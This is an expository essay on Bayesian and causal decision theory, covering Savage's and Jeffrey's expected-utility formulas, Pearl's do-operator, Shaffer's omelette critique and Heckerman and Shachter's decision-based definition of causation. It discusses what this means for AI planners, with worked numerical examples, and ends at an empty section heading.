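# Causal models in decision theory and their role in designing AI planners

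## Acts, states, outcomes and the difference between observing and doing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. On the standard view, Bayesian decision theory, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, and the utilities measure how much it values each outcome. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and can be used to compute what would happen if somebody set a variable to a chosen value. People who design AI planners, programs that choose actions by predicting their results, have borrowed from both, but they disagree about whether a planner that uses Bayesian decision theory also needs a causal model.

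### Two formulas for expected utility

Decision theory usually represents a decision as a table. Each row is an act, one of the options open to the agent. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that the act does not determine. Each cell holds an outcome or its utility. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum gives the example of someone who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and thinks the probability of rain is 0.30.

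| | Rain (0.30) | Dry (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −10 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.7. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.30 × (−10) + 0.70 × 0 = −3. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice, even though the day will probably be dry.

This way of calculating comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book of 1954 treats an act as a function from states to outcomes. If a(s) is the outcome of act a in state s, then

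EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a(s))

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, such as completeness and transitivity, then the agent chooses as if it were maximising this sum. The preferences also determine a single probability function over the states, and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

In Savage's formula, only states have probabilities, and these are the same for every act. The function a already specifies what the act brings about in each state. Whoever draws up the table has to know that umbrellas keep off rain and fill in the outcomes accordingly, because the calculation can't establish it.

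Problems arise when the act influences the state. Titelbaum uses an old example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 18 with study and 20 without it, since study is tiresome, and failing is worth −5 with study and −3 without. Not studying is therefore two points better whether the student passes or fails, so if both acts must use the same probabilities, the student should not study. The argument fails because studying raises the chance of passing. Savage knew about such cases and required the states to be independent of the acts. For a smoker thinking of quitting, the natural states are the possible lengths of the smoker's life, but smoking affects those. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Savage's theory would call for states that describe the smoker's physiological propensity to react to smoking. Such states solve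 the problem, but the modeller needs a fair amount of causal knowledge to find them before the calculation can begin.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey offered a way around the search for suitable states in 1965. Jeffrey let the probabilities vary with the act:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, P(o and a) divided by P(a). Suppose the student puts the chance of passing at 0.9 with study and 0.3 without. Studying then scores 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (−5) = 15.7, and not studying scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−3) = 3.9. Studying scores higher, so this rule avoids the bad argument without changing the columns of the table.

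The two formulas agree whenever the act carries no information about the state. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of an outcome given an act is the sum of P(s | a) over the states in which that act yields that outcome. If P(s | a) equals P(s), this sum equals Savage's. The umbrella example meets this condition, since carrying an umbrella is no evidence about the weather (unless its owner has heard a forecast that the calculation leaves out).

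Jeffrey's quantity weights each outcome by P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given evidence that act a is performed. This matters when observing an act and performing it have different implications for the outcome. Titelbaum describes the quantity as the "news value" of a proposition, or how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. A fan can compute it for the proposition that a favourite player will be on the field tonight, despite having no control over that. Because news value doesn't depend on control, an agent that wants to change the world may need a different quantity.

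### Seeing wet grass and wetting it

Seeing wet grass in the morning gives someone reason to think that it rained, but wetting the grass with a hose does not. *Causal reasoning in the sprinkler network*, a classroom exercise, has probability tables for a small world in which clouds affect both the sprinkler and the rain, either of which can wet the grass. The probability of rain in that world is 0.50. It rises to about 0.71 when one observes that the grass is wet, but stays at 0.50 when one wets it oneself.

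The notation for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(rain | wet) is the probability of rain if one observes that the grass is wet, and P(rain | do(wet)) is the probability of rain if one makes the grass wet. The second kind is called an interventional probability.

Computing them requires a causal graph, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. *Causality* (Pearl, 2019) draws an arrow toward the variable that responds to the other, so the arrow runs from fire to smoke because smoke responds to fire. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its direct causes, and the product of these tables is the joint probability of all the variables in the graph. An intervention do(a) deletes the arrows into one variable, fixes that variable at the value a, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. This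 is justified because the arrows represent separate mechanisms. For example, operating a sprinkler's switch by hand overrides whatever used to turn the sprinkler on, but it doesn't change how rain wets a lawn.

Three variables are enough to show why this matters for choice. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, use the severity of a headache, the dose of aspirin that the sufferer takes, and the time the headache lasts. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, worse headaches last longer, and aspirin shortens them. So the graph has three arrows:

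- severity → dose
- severity → duration
- dose → duration

Now let an experimenter set everyone's dose. The arrow from severity to dose disappears, because the dose no longer responds to the headache, and the other two stay. Write h for severity, d for dose and y for duration. Among people who choose their own dose,

P(y | d) = Σₕ P(h | d) P(y | h, d)

and when the experimenter sets it,

P(y | do(d)) = Σₕ P(h) P(y | h, d)

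The last factor is the same in both lines because aspirin works the same way in the body whoever decided on the dose. The weights differ because when we observe a high dose, we learn that the headache was probably bad, and P(h | d) takes that into account. We learn nothing about the headache from a dose we assign ourselves, so in that case the weight is just P(h).

The difference between observing and doing can reverse the conclusion. With the parameter values in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' illustration, people who take double the dose have headaches that last about 55% longer on average, yet doubling everybody's dose would halve the expected duration. Severity is a *confounder* here, a common cause of the act and the outcome that makes P(y | d) differ from P(y | do(d)). *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a hidden variable U fixes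 both X and Y, and X has no influence on Y. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 doesn't change the probability that Y = 1.

It is natural to ask which of the two probabilities belongs in Jeffrey's formula, and on that evidential and causal decision theorists part ways.

### Planners that learn

A planner, in the sense that matters for AI, tries out its options in simulation before it acts. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives the example of a coding agent that is about to run a change to a database. The change is valid and does what the user requested, but it also silently drops a constraint on which other services depend, and the damage shows up a step or two later. To catch this, the agent needs something that can predict where each candidate action will lead, so that it can discard the dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning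 in which an agent learns to collect reward, that something is usually a transition model: the probabilities P(next state | state, action). ("State" has a different sense in this field. It means the current situation of the environment, which actions certainly do change, and not a column of Savage's table.)

A planner is *learned* if its transition model or policy comes from data rather than from a programmer. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of a planner with a learned model into two jobs, estimating the transition model and then using it to find the best action. Savage and Jeffrey offer much more on the second job than on the first, where the origin of the data begins to matter.

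Gasse and colleagues explain this with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person should press A, because P(open | do(A)) is 0.6 and P(open | do(B)) is 0.4. If that person tallies many presses of each button, the success rates will approach these figures. But if the records come from someone with normal sight who always picks the right button, they will show both buttons opening the door every time. A planner that cannot see the light and uses these frequencies as its transition model will predict that both buttons always work, so it will have no reason to prefer either.

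Savage's theorem shows that any agent that satisfies its axioms acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function, but it does not explain where the probabilities come from. *General agents contain world models* (2025) observes that one can use the theorem to fit a set of transition probabilities to an agent's behaviour. The same paper points out that one may also be able to fit a world model and a utility function to a policy that picks actions at random, even though such a policy learned no model. The theorem describes an agent whose choices are consistent with one another, but it does not give an engineer a method for making the agent's predictions accurate.

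### What the question might mean

"Does a planner need a causal model?" has at least two readings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One reading of the question is whether the planner must contain an explicit graph, a do-operator or some equivalent device. Pearl has written that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", while the statistician Andrew Gelman has said he is baffled by the habit of putting statistical problems into causal structures. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who quote both, argue that no special device is needed. They write a single probability model with two sets of variables, one for the world in which people decide for themselves whether to take aspirin and one for the world in which somebody assigns it, and state which probabilities the two worlds share. Ordinary conditioning then gives the effect of assigning aspirin.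 Madapathi similarly argues that if a planner conditions on its own action and the full state, and no hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, then P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal, and a generic predictor can learn them from enough suitable data without any causal machinery.

On the other reading, the question is whether the planner must get causal knowledge from somewhere, in whatever form. Pearl's example of fire and smoke strongly suggests that it does. Any joint distribution over the two variables factors both as P(fire) P(smoke | fire) and as P(smoke) P(fire | smoke), so it fits an arrow in either direction. If the arrow runs from fire to smoke, clearing the smoke with a fan leaves the probability of fire at P(fire), but if it runs from smoke to fire, the probability falls to P(fire | no smoke). No amount of passive observation of these two variables can show which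 prediction is right. That takes an experiment, the order of events in time, or an assumption about how the world works. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention is a feature of the causal model that generates a distribution, and is not contained in the distribution itself.

One can therefore consistently hold that causal information is necessary but special causal machinery is not. Mlodozeniec and colleagues take roughly this position. They reject the need for special notation but insist on substantial modelling assumptions. One of these, that aspirin works the same way in both of their worlds, is a causal assumption regardless of notation.

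Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, argue that Savage's theorem relies on purely associative information, so an agent who follows it weighs consequences by P(c | a) when it should use P(c | do(a)). This criticism seems fair to Jeffrey's version of Bayesian decision theory but less fair to Savage's, whose formula contains no P(c | a). A Savage act specifies what will happen in each state, which is most naturally interpreted as very detailed causal information. However, Savage's theory assumes the agent already has this information and doesn't help an agent that lacks it.

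Arguments about planners tend to conflate three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. First, an agent may not know what its acts will lead to, so it cannot fill in the outcomes in its decision table. Second, it may treat an act as evidence about things the act does not cause, and choose the act because it is a sign of something good. Third, it may learn from data generated by another agent's policy, and wrongly assume that what happened when others chose an action is what would happen if it took that action itself.

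## Savage's omelette: a planner that does not know what its acts will do

Savage introduced acts, states and outcomes with a story about an omelette, and critics have used the same story to ask what an agent must know before it can draw up a decision table. Savage (1972), the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), describes a cook who finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook must either use it or waste it. The three possible acts are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer for inspection, or throw it away.

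In *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, Shaffer (2008) argues that such tables omit something human and machine planners need. The numbers in brackets are the utilities Shaffer assigns to the outcomes.

| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (6) | no omelette, five good eggs wasted (1) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (4) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (3) |
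| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (5) |

If the egg is as likely to be good as rotten, as Shaffer assumes, all three acts have an expected utility of 3.5 and the cook may do any of them. A fresher egg makes a clearer example. If it is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, compared with 3.9 for breaking it into the saucer and 2.3 for throwing it away.

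### The same kitchen under different laws

Whoever fills in this table has to know some facts about cooking, for instance that one rotten egg ruins five good ones. Shaffer asks why we should assume the agent knows this, and imagines a world with different laws, where a rotten egg added to five good ones makes a good six-egg omelette and six good eggs in one bowl ruin each other.

Shaffer also changes the utilities for this second world, although the worlds should differ only in their laws, not in the cook's tastes. For example, a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted goes from 2 to 3. Shaffer also miscalculates the value of breaking the egg into the bowl as 3.5, and recommends throwing the egg away. The utilities given for the bowl, 2 and 6, average 4, which ties with throwing the egg away. It is better to keep the first scale throughout. The loss of all six eggs is a new outcome, so we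 can set its utility to 0, or to −2 if there is also a saucer to wash, since washing a saucer lowers the utility by 2 in the first table.

| | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six good eggs wasted (0) | six-egg omelette (6) |
| Break into saucer | six good eggs wasted, saucer to wash (−2) | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (4) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (2) | five-egg omelette (5) |

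With even odds on the egg, the bowl now scores 3, the saucer 1 and throwing the egg away 3.5, so Shaffer's recommendation still holds after the correction. The reversal is much larger with the fresher egg, although the cook's tastes and opinion of the egg are the same as before. The bowl drops from 5.5 to 0.6, and throwing the egg away, still at 2.3, becomes the best act.

The saucer row is also strange because it has the cook tip the egg into the bowl whatever the inspection reveals, whereas a cook who knew the odd laws would add a rotten egg and discard a good one. (That plan scores 0.4 with the fresher egg, so it doesn't change the ranking.) "Break into saucer" is a two-step plan, and the sensible second step depends on the laws.

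Shaffer calls Savage's identification of acts with functions from states to outcomes metaphysically dubious. As far as logic goes, breaking the egg might turn the other eggs to gold or make them fly away, so an agent ignorant of the laws of nature cannot tell which function "breaking the egg" is. This is a practical problem for a robot, because its designer can give it a list of motor commands, but that list does not specify what outcome each command produces in each state.

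Shaffer uses this to explain why decision theory has nonetheless worked in AI. Programmers give the system causal laws beforehand, then test it in a small simulated world that obeys those laws. Shaffer rejects the defence that the omission is an idealisation, like the constant masses of classical mechanics. On Shaffer's view, an idealisation is justified by approximating a more realistic theory, and nobody has supplied one here. This argument depends on whether decision theory can represent an agent's ignorance of the laws.

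### Making the unknown law part of the state

Savage had anticipated the objection. He grants that a person might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. There are then four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten, and in either case it may or may not be true that one rotten egg would spoil the omelette.

The same move works for Shaffer's two worlds. Let q be the cook's probability for the odd laws, and suppose that the laws and the freshness of the egg are independent. With the fresher egg,

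EU(bowl) = (1 − q) × 5.5 + q × 0.6 = 5.5 − 4.9q

and throwing the egg away scores 2.3 under either set of laws. The bowl is the better choice as long as q is below about 0.65. A cook who gives the odd laws a probability of 0.1 should therefore break the egg into the bowl, with an expected utility of 5.01. The cook has not found out which laws hold, and the calculation uses nothing beyond Savage's original formula.

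So a decision table can represent ignorance of causal laws. Savage thought it obvious that the solution was fully general, "though a thoroughgoing analysis might not be trivial." Shaffer quotes the passage but stops just before that qualification, which would have helped the argument.

The larger table doesn't specify what q should be. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that someone who starts by assigning zero probability to smoking being dangerous will still assign it zero after any evidence, without violating any axiom. A cook who is certain of the wrong law would likewise remain certain of it.

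### Jeffrey's conversion

Jeffrey (1977) explored Savage's claim of generality in *Savage's Omelet*. According to Shaffer, the argument begins with two conditions that a Savage table must meet. The states must be independent of the acts, and the table must be deterministic, meaning that each act and state together fix a single outcome.

If the states in the smoker's decision about quitting are living to at least 65 and dying before then, the table satisfies determinism but not independence. To fix this, Jeffrey replaces the two columns with four, each specifying what would happen under both acts. The probabilities here are illustrative.

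| | Live either way (0.50) | Live only if smoking (0.05) | Live only if quitting (0.25) | Die either way (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | live | live | die | die |
| Quit | live | die | live | die |

Each column is a *response function*, which lists the outcome each available act would produce. (Later researchers defined causation in terms of such functions.) The probability of living to 65 is 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 for someone who smokes and 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 for someone who quits. If living to 65 is worth 10 and the pleasure of smoking is worth 3, smoking scores 5.5 + 3 = 8.5 and quitting scores 7.5, so this smoker should keep smoking.

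Jeffrey concluded that in practice nobody needs to perform the conversion. The original two-column table gives the same expected utilities if one fills it with the conditional probabilities P(live | smoke) and P(live | quit), which are ordinary statistics. If he is right, the agent needs no causal knowledge.

The two calculations do agree if smokers have the same mix of response functions as everyone else, since P(live | smoke) is then 0.55. But suppose that half of the people like our smoker smoke, and that the mix differs between the groups:

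| | Live either way | Live only if smoking | Live only if quitting | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who smoke | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Those who quit | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The averages over both groups equal the probabilities used before, so in the converted table smoking still scores 8.5 and quitting 7.5. But the conditional probabilities are now 0.45 and 0.85, which give smoking 7.5 and quitting 8.5. The recommendation reverses because smoking is now a sign of frailty, which it did not cause. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about cases of this kind.

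The two calculations agree under a slightly weaker condition than full independence, namely that performing an act is no evidence about whether that same act would turn out well. Savage's framework assigns no probabilities to acts, so it cannot state even this condition in probabilistic terms. *Lecture 3* makes the same point about independence in general.

The conversion still requires causal knowledge. "Live only if quitting" is a causal claim about a person's body, so anyone who gives it a probability of 0.25 holds a causal opinion. The conversion moves such opinions from the table's cells to its column headings, with the advantage that the agent can then be unsure about them. Skyrms (1990) judged that Savage's theory gives the right answers provided one chooses states that the acts do not causally influence, and response functions are designed to be such states.

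### Can "if I did this, that would follow" have a probability?

Shaffer has another argument, and it is the more ambitious one. A complete table, on this view, needs a probability for every statement of the form "if I did a, and the state were s and the laws were L, then outcome o would result". Writing A > C for "if A were the case, C would be the case", Shaffer proposes that each term of the expected-utility sum should look like this:

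P(s) × P(L) × u(o) × P((a and s and L) > o)

The problem is how to interpret the last factor. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of a conditional, P(A > C), cannot in general equal the conditional probability P(C | A), which is the obvious interpretation. His later paper *Probabilities of Conditionals II* closes some loopholes in the proof.

The short version in *Probability and triviality* assumes that the equation holds for every rational probability function, and that a rational function remains rational after one conditions it on new information. Take any A that is compatible both with C and with its negation. By the law of total probability,

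P(A > C) = P(A > C | C) P(C) + P(A > C | not C) P(not C)

We can now apply the equation to the probability function that results from learning C. Under that function C is certain, so the probability of C given A is 1, and P(A > C | C) must be 1. Under the function that results from learning "not C", the probability of C given A is 0, so P(A > C | not C) must be 0. Weighting these values by P(C) and P(not C) gives P(A > C) = P(C). The equation also makes P(A > C) equal to P(C | A), so P(C | A) = P(C).

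This would mean that nothing is ever evidence for anything else. Learning that a car had crashed would not change the probability that its airbag went off. In the smoking example with independent response functions and equal numbers of smokers and quitters, P(live | smoke) is 0.55 and P(live) is 0.65, but the equation would force them to be equal.

The proof is sound, but it is less damaging to decision theory than Shaffer supposes. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, Stalnaker (1980) had already proposed computing expected utility from P(A > S) instead of P(S | A), because the agent wants to compare what would happen under different acts, and evidence alone doesn't settle that. If the two quantities were always equal, Stalnaker's formula would be equivalent to Jeffrey's and have no purpose. Lewis's proof rules out one general method of obtaining the probabilities of such conditionals,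 but it doesn't show that they have none.

Philosophers also dispute the proof's scope. Pruss shows in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality* that one can extend any probability space with a new conditional that satisfies the equation for that space's probabilities, along with several axioms for conditionals. In *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024) argue that a later triviality proof by Alan Hájek is too permissive about what counts as a rational update.

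### Two repairs that Shaffer rejects

Allan Gibbard and William Harper tried to show that the equation still holds for decisions. If the agent performs A, then "O would follow from A" is true exactly when O is true, so P(A > O | A) = P(O | A). If the act is also not evidence for or against the conditional, then P(A > O | A) = P(A > O), and the equation follows. The derivation uses the axiom that if A > O is false, then A > not-O is true.

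Shaffer rejects the axiom and cites an example of Quine's. It seems wrong to say that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been Italian, and equally wrong to say that they wouldn't have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* raises the same problem for coins, which is closer to what a planner faces. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 probability of flipping a fair coin, and "it would land heads if I flipped it" is true only when the agent flips the coin and gets heads. That conditional then has a probability of 0.2, and so does the one for tails. The two weights add up to 0.4 instead of 1, so an expected utility computed from them is meaningless.

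So Shaffer is right that Gibbard and Harper's approach needs an assumption that may fail for chancy acts. Response functions need the same assumption, since a complete list of outcomes would have to include how an unflipped coin would have landed.

An agent that learns about its own decisions also faces a timing problem. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that an agent's probabilities for counterfactuals about its own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once it conditions on the act. To keep the two distinct, the agent must evaluate its options with the probabilities it had before conditioning on any of them.

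Lewis himself suggested *imaging*. An agent's beliefs assign a probability to each possible world. Conditioning on A sets the probability of worlds where A is false to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging on A instead moves the probability of each world where A is false to the most similar world where A is true. P(A > C) is then the probability of C after the move. In the smoking example where the groups differ, suppose the most similar world is the one where the person has the same response function. Imaging on smoking then turns every quitter into a smoker without changing their response function, and gives a 0.55 probability of living, while conditioning gives 0.45.

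Shaffer objects that the shift in belief is only pretended, so there is no fact about what the new probabilities are. To know them, the agent would have to know what it would believe if it were certain of A, which is another counterfactual that needs imaging, and so on without end. This objection seems mistaken. Imaging is a calculation on the agent's present probabilities and does not predict its future state of mind, just as one can calculate P(C | A) without predicting how one would react to learning A. Shaffer's other objection, that nobody has properly explained what counts as a minimal change, is much better. In the example, the answer depended on holding constitutions fixed, and one has to know already that smoking doesn't affect them to justify doing so, which means that imaging can't provide the causal knowledge it uses.

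### Chances as states

Both the coin and the triviality proof lose their force if the states describe chances. Brian Skyrms and Lewis worked out theories of this kind in the early 1980s. In Skyrms's version, K is a full specification of the factors that the agent cannot influence, and the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σₖ P(K) Σₒ P(o | K, a) u(o)

For the smoker, one such hypothesis might be that the chance of living to 65 is 0.55 with smoking and 0.75 without, and another that it is 0.65 in either case. If the smoker gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the overall chances are 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.57 with smoking and 0.73 without. Such hypotheses also work for an unflipped coin. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives heads and tails a chance of one half each, without specifying how the coin would have landed.

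In this formula, K is an ordinary proposition about the world and P(o | K, a) is an ordinary conditional probability. Neither is the probability of an "if … would" statement, so Lewis's proof doesn't apply to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories build causality into the states, so they need no special causal probabilities. Shaffer dismisses Lewis's 1981 theory because it relies on imaging, but imaging does not appear in the formula. The claim that nobody has a coherent way to put causal uncertainty into an expected-utility calculation is therefore too strong.

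Shaffer raises a worry against the philosopher Paul Weirich that is harder to answer. If an agent has no idea what its acts can do, every outcome is possible for every act, and nothing distinguishes one act from another. For example, if the four response functions in the smoking table are equally probable, the probability of living is 0.5 for both acts. Experience helps less than one would hope. Suppose an agent has a hundred acts, each of which either always succeeds or always fails, and it considers all the response functions equally likely. If it tries one act and succeeds, it learns that this act always succeeds, but its probability of success for each of the other ninety-nine is still 0.5.

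The agent can learn about one act from another only if it starts with beliefs that connect them, such as the belief that rotten eggs affect a cake the same way they affect an omelette. A causal model is one way to write down such connections.

### How fast the states multiply

The number of response functions grows quickly. n acts and m possible outcomes give mⁿ functions, because each act can be paired with any outcome. The smoker has two acts and two outcomes, so there are 2² = 4. The cook has three acts, and the two egg tables contain eight different outcomes in total, so there are 8³ = 512.

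Planning makes this far worse, because Savage treats a chain of decisions as a single choice among complete plans. An agent that takes ten steps, with four possible actions at each, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. If each plan can only succeed or fail, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 response functions, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

Carried to its logical extreme, the principle "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one policy for their whole life at the outset. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and noted that people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. His remedy was to confine each decision to a small world with few states, though he admitted that he had no general criteria for selecting one. A designer faces the same problem when deciding which variables a planner should represent.

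Gilboa and colleagues add that Savage's theorem requires preferences among all the acts definable on the states, including many that nobody could perform. In an example with two urns and two colours of ball, there are four states and four bets on offer, but 16 definable acts. With ten acts and two outcomes, there are 1,024 response functions, and the number of definable acts has 309 digits. The agent also never learns which state was the true one, because a state lists the results of all the acts and the agent performs only one. A president who rescues a failing bank will not learn what would have happened without the rescue. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the axioms are much less compelling for states that an analyst has constructed than for states that the problem itself provides.

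A planner seldom needs a probability for every response function. The smoker's decision depended on two probabilities, 0.55 and 0.75. These are compatible with any probability of "live either way" from 0.30 to 0.55, and the expected utilities are the same throughout that range. The smoker therefore doesn't need the exact figure, which would be very hard to discover because nobody can both smoke and quit. Likewise, a choice among ten acts with two possible outcomes requires ten probabilities, not 1,024.

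Even with this saving, the ten-step planner would need a separate number for each of a million plans. It needs a model that predicts the results of long plans by combining predictions for single steps, which works only if the same mechanisms operate across plans. The counting argument is a strong reason to give a planner structured knowledge of what its actions do, but not a reason to abandon expected utility.

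### Shaffer's alternative

Shaffer draws the other conclusion and recommends simple heuristics, in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer. The best known is Take the Best, a rule for choosing between two options. If the agent recognises only one of them, it picks that one. If it recognises both, it goes through its cues in order, starting with the one that has been most reliable, until a cue favours one option, and picks that option. To judge which of two German cities is larger, it might check which has a team in the Bundesliga, the country's top football division. A variant called Minimalist tries the cues in random order, and another, Take the Last, starts with the cue that decided the previous problem.

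These rules need little computation and no counterfactuals, and Shaffer cites work by Gigerenzer and others in which they do remarkably well. But the football cue works because cities with a team tend to be large, and a mayor could not rely on acquiring a team to make the city grow. Cue validities are statistical associations, so an agent that uses them to choose interventions can make the same mistake as someone who judges aspirin by how often its heaviest users have headaches.

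Shaffer also commends Terry Connolly's "action-first" approach, in which an agent with little idea of what its acts will do tries something and sees what happens. This addresses the ignorance that the omelette example exposed, because the agent gathers evidence about its own interventions. The approach suits a cook who can spare a few eggs, but it works much less well for a planner when one mistake may be irreversible. Such a planner has to predict the result of an act it has never tried.

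## Defining cause and effect from choices: Heckerman and Shachter's proposal

Shaffer criticizes decision theory because a Savage table presupposes knowledge of what acts would do, but the decision analysts David Heckerman and Ross Shachter use that knowledge to define cause and effect. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines them in terms of Savage's acts, states and outcomes, developing an idea from their earlier paper *A Decision-Based View of Causality*.

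Heckerman and Shachter thought Pearl's framework needed a foundation, because it takes interventions on a variable as a basic notion. Suppose we give someone a large sum of money and tell them it is stolen. If they don't care where money comes from, we have intervened on their wealth alone. A more typical person would also be unhappy about the theft, so the gift affects happiness directly as well as through wealth. We therefore need some causal knowledge before we can tell whether an action is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

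### Variables that a choice can and cannot change

Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether to recommend a drug. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover. A state has to specify what the patient would do, and how the patient would fare, under either recommendation. Here are four of the twelve states they consider possible:

| State | If the doctor recommends the drug | If the doctor advises against it |
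|---|---|---|
| Follows advice, drug helps | takes it, recovers | doesn't take it, stays ill |
| Follows advice, recovers anyway | takes it, recovers | doesn't take it, recovers |
| Always takes it, recovers | takes it, recovers | takes it, recovers |
| Never takes it, stays ill | doesn't take it, stays ill | doesn't take it, stays ill |

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every possible state, it has the same value whatever the agent chooses. In symbols, X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂] for every state s and every pair of choices d₁ and d₂, where X[s, d] is the value of X in state s after choice d. The patient's genotype is unresponsive to the recommendation, but recovery is responsive because in the top row it depends on what the doctor says.

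An unresponsive variable is always probabilistically independent of the decision, but a variable can be independent of the decision and still be responsive to it. Someone who bets on a fair coin wins with probability ½ whether they call heads or tails, so winning is independent of the call. Winning is still responsive to the call because, however the coin lands, the other call would have changed whether they won.

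X is unresponsive *in states limited by Y* if the decision cannot change X without also changing Y:

Y[s, d₁] = Y[s, d₂] implies X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂]

Each state specifies which of the four combinations of taking the drug and recovering would follow each of the two recommendations, so there are 4² = 16 conceivable states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers but not whether the patient takes the drug. In the remaining twelve, recovery is, in their terms, unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the drug.

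The *causes* of x with respect to a set of decisions are then the variables in any minimal set C such that x is unresponsive to those decisions in states limited by C. Taking the drug is thus a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

Heckerman and Shachter define causes with respect to a particular set of decisions. Their definition implies that every cause must itself be responsive to those decisions, so in this example genotype causes nothing, even if it strongly affects who recovers. If the doctor could also offer a gene therapy, genotype would become responsive and could be a cause. Someone may likewise believe that sex causes breast cancer with respect to microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to an operation at birth.

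The definition also makes winning the coin bet and calling the coin correctly causes of each other, because the two always go together. This symmetry disappears if the person tossing the coin might cheat, but people don't ordinarily say that two things cause each other just because they always go together.

### Mapping variables, set decisions and canonical form

A *mapping variable* X(Y) specifies which value X would take for each value of Y. For the link from recommendation to taking the drug, it has four values: the patient follows the advice, defies it, always takes the drug, or never does. For the link from taking the drug to recovery, the four values are that the drug helps, the drug harms, the patient recovers either way, or the patient recovers in neither case. These are response functions again, but the second mapping variable connects two outcomes instead of an act and an outcome.

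That extension creates a difficulty. If a patient takes the drug whatever the doctor says, nothing the doctor chooses would show whether the drug helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. The state and the act do not determine which is true, so the second mapping variable has no definite value.

The remedy is to add a *set decision* for taking the drug, with the options "make the patient take it", "make the patient not take it" and "do nothing". (The journal article calls this an atomic intervention.) A set decision must affect everything else only through the variable it sets. The companion paper *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, also from 1995, suggests a secret injection, which would qualify if the drug has no placebo effect. Physical force would not qualify if the struggle made the patient worse. A set decision can be purely hypothetical, so nobody has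 to be able to carry it out.

With these pieces one can draw an *influence diagram*, a graph of decisions and chance variables that decision analysts have used since the 1970s. In an ordinary influence diagram, an arrow into a chance variable only signals probabilistic dependence. In *canonical form*, every variable that responds to a decision lies downstream of one and is a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty sits in variables that the decisions cannot change. The doctor's diagram, without its set decision, has these arrows:

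- recommendation → takes drug → recovers
- response to advice → takes drug
- response to drug → recovers
- genotype → response to advice
- genotype → response to drug

In the full version of Pearl's causal model, an equation computes each variable from its direct causes, any intervention on it and a random disturbance. Heckerman and Shachter prove that the canonical diagram yields equations of the same form if every chance variable has its own set decision, and its causes are its parents and that set decision.

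| Canonical form | Pearl's model |
|---|---|
| Set decision | Intervention do(x) |
| Causes of x, apart from its set decision | Parents of x in the graph |
| Mapping variable for x | Random disturbance of x |
| Unresponsive to the decisions | Exogenous |

Pearl requires the disturbances to be independent of one another, whereas mapping variables may be dependent, as they are here through genotype.

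### Which dependencies a planner can ignore

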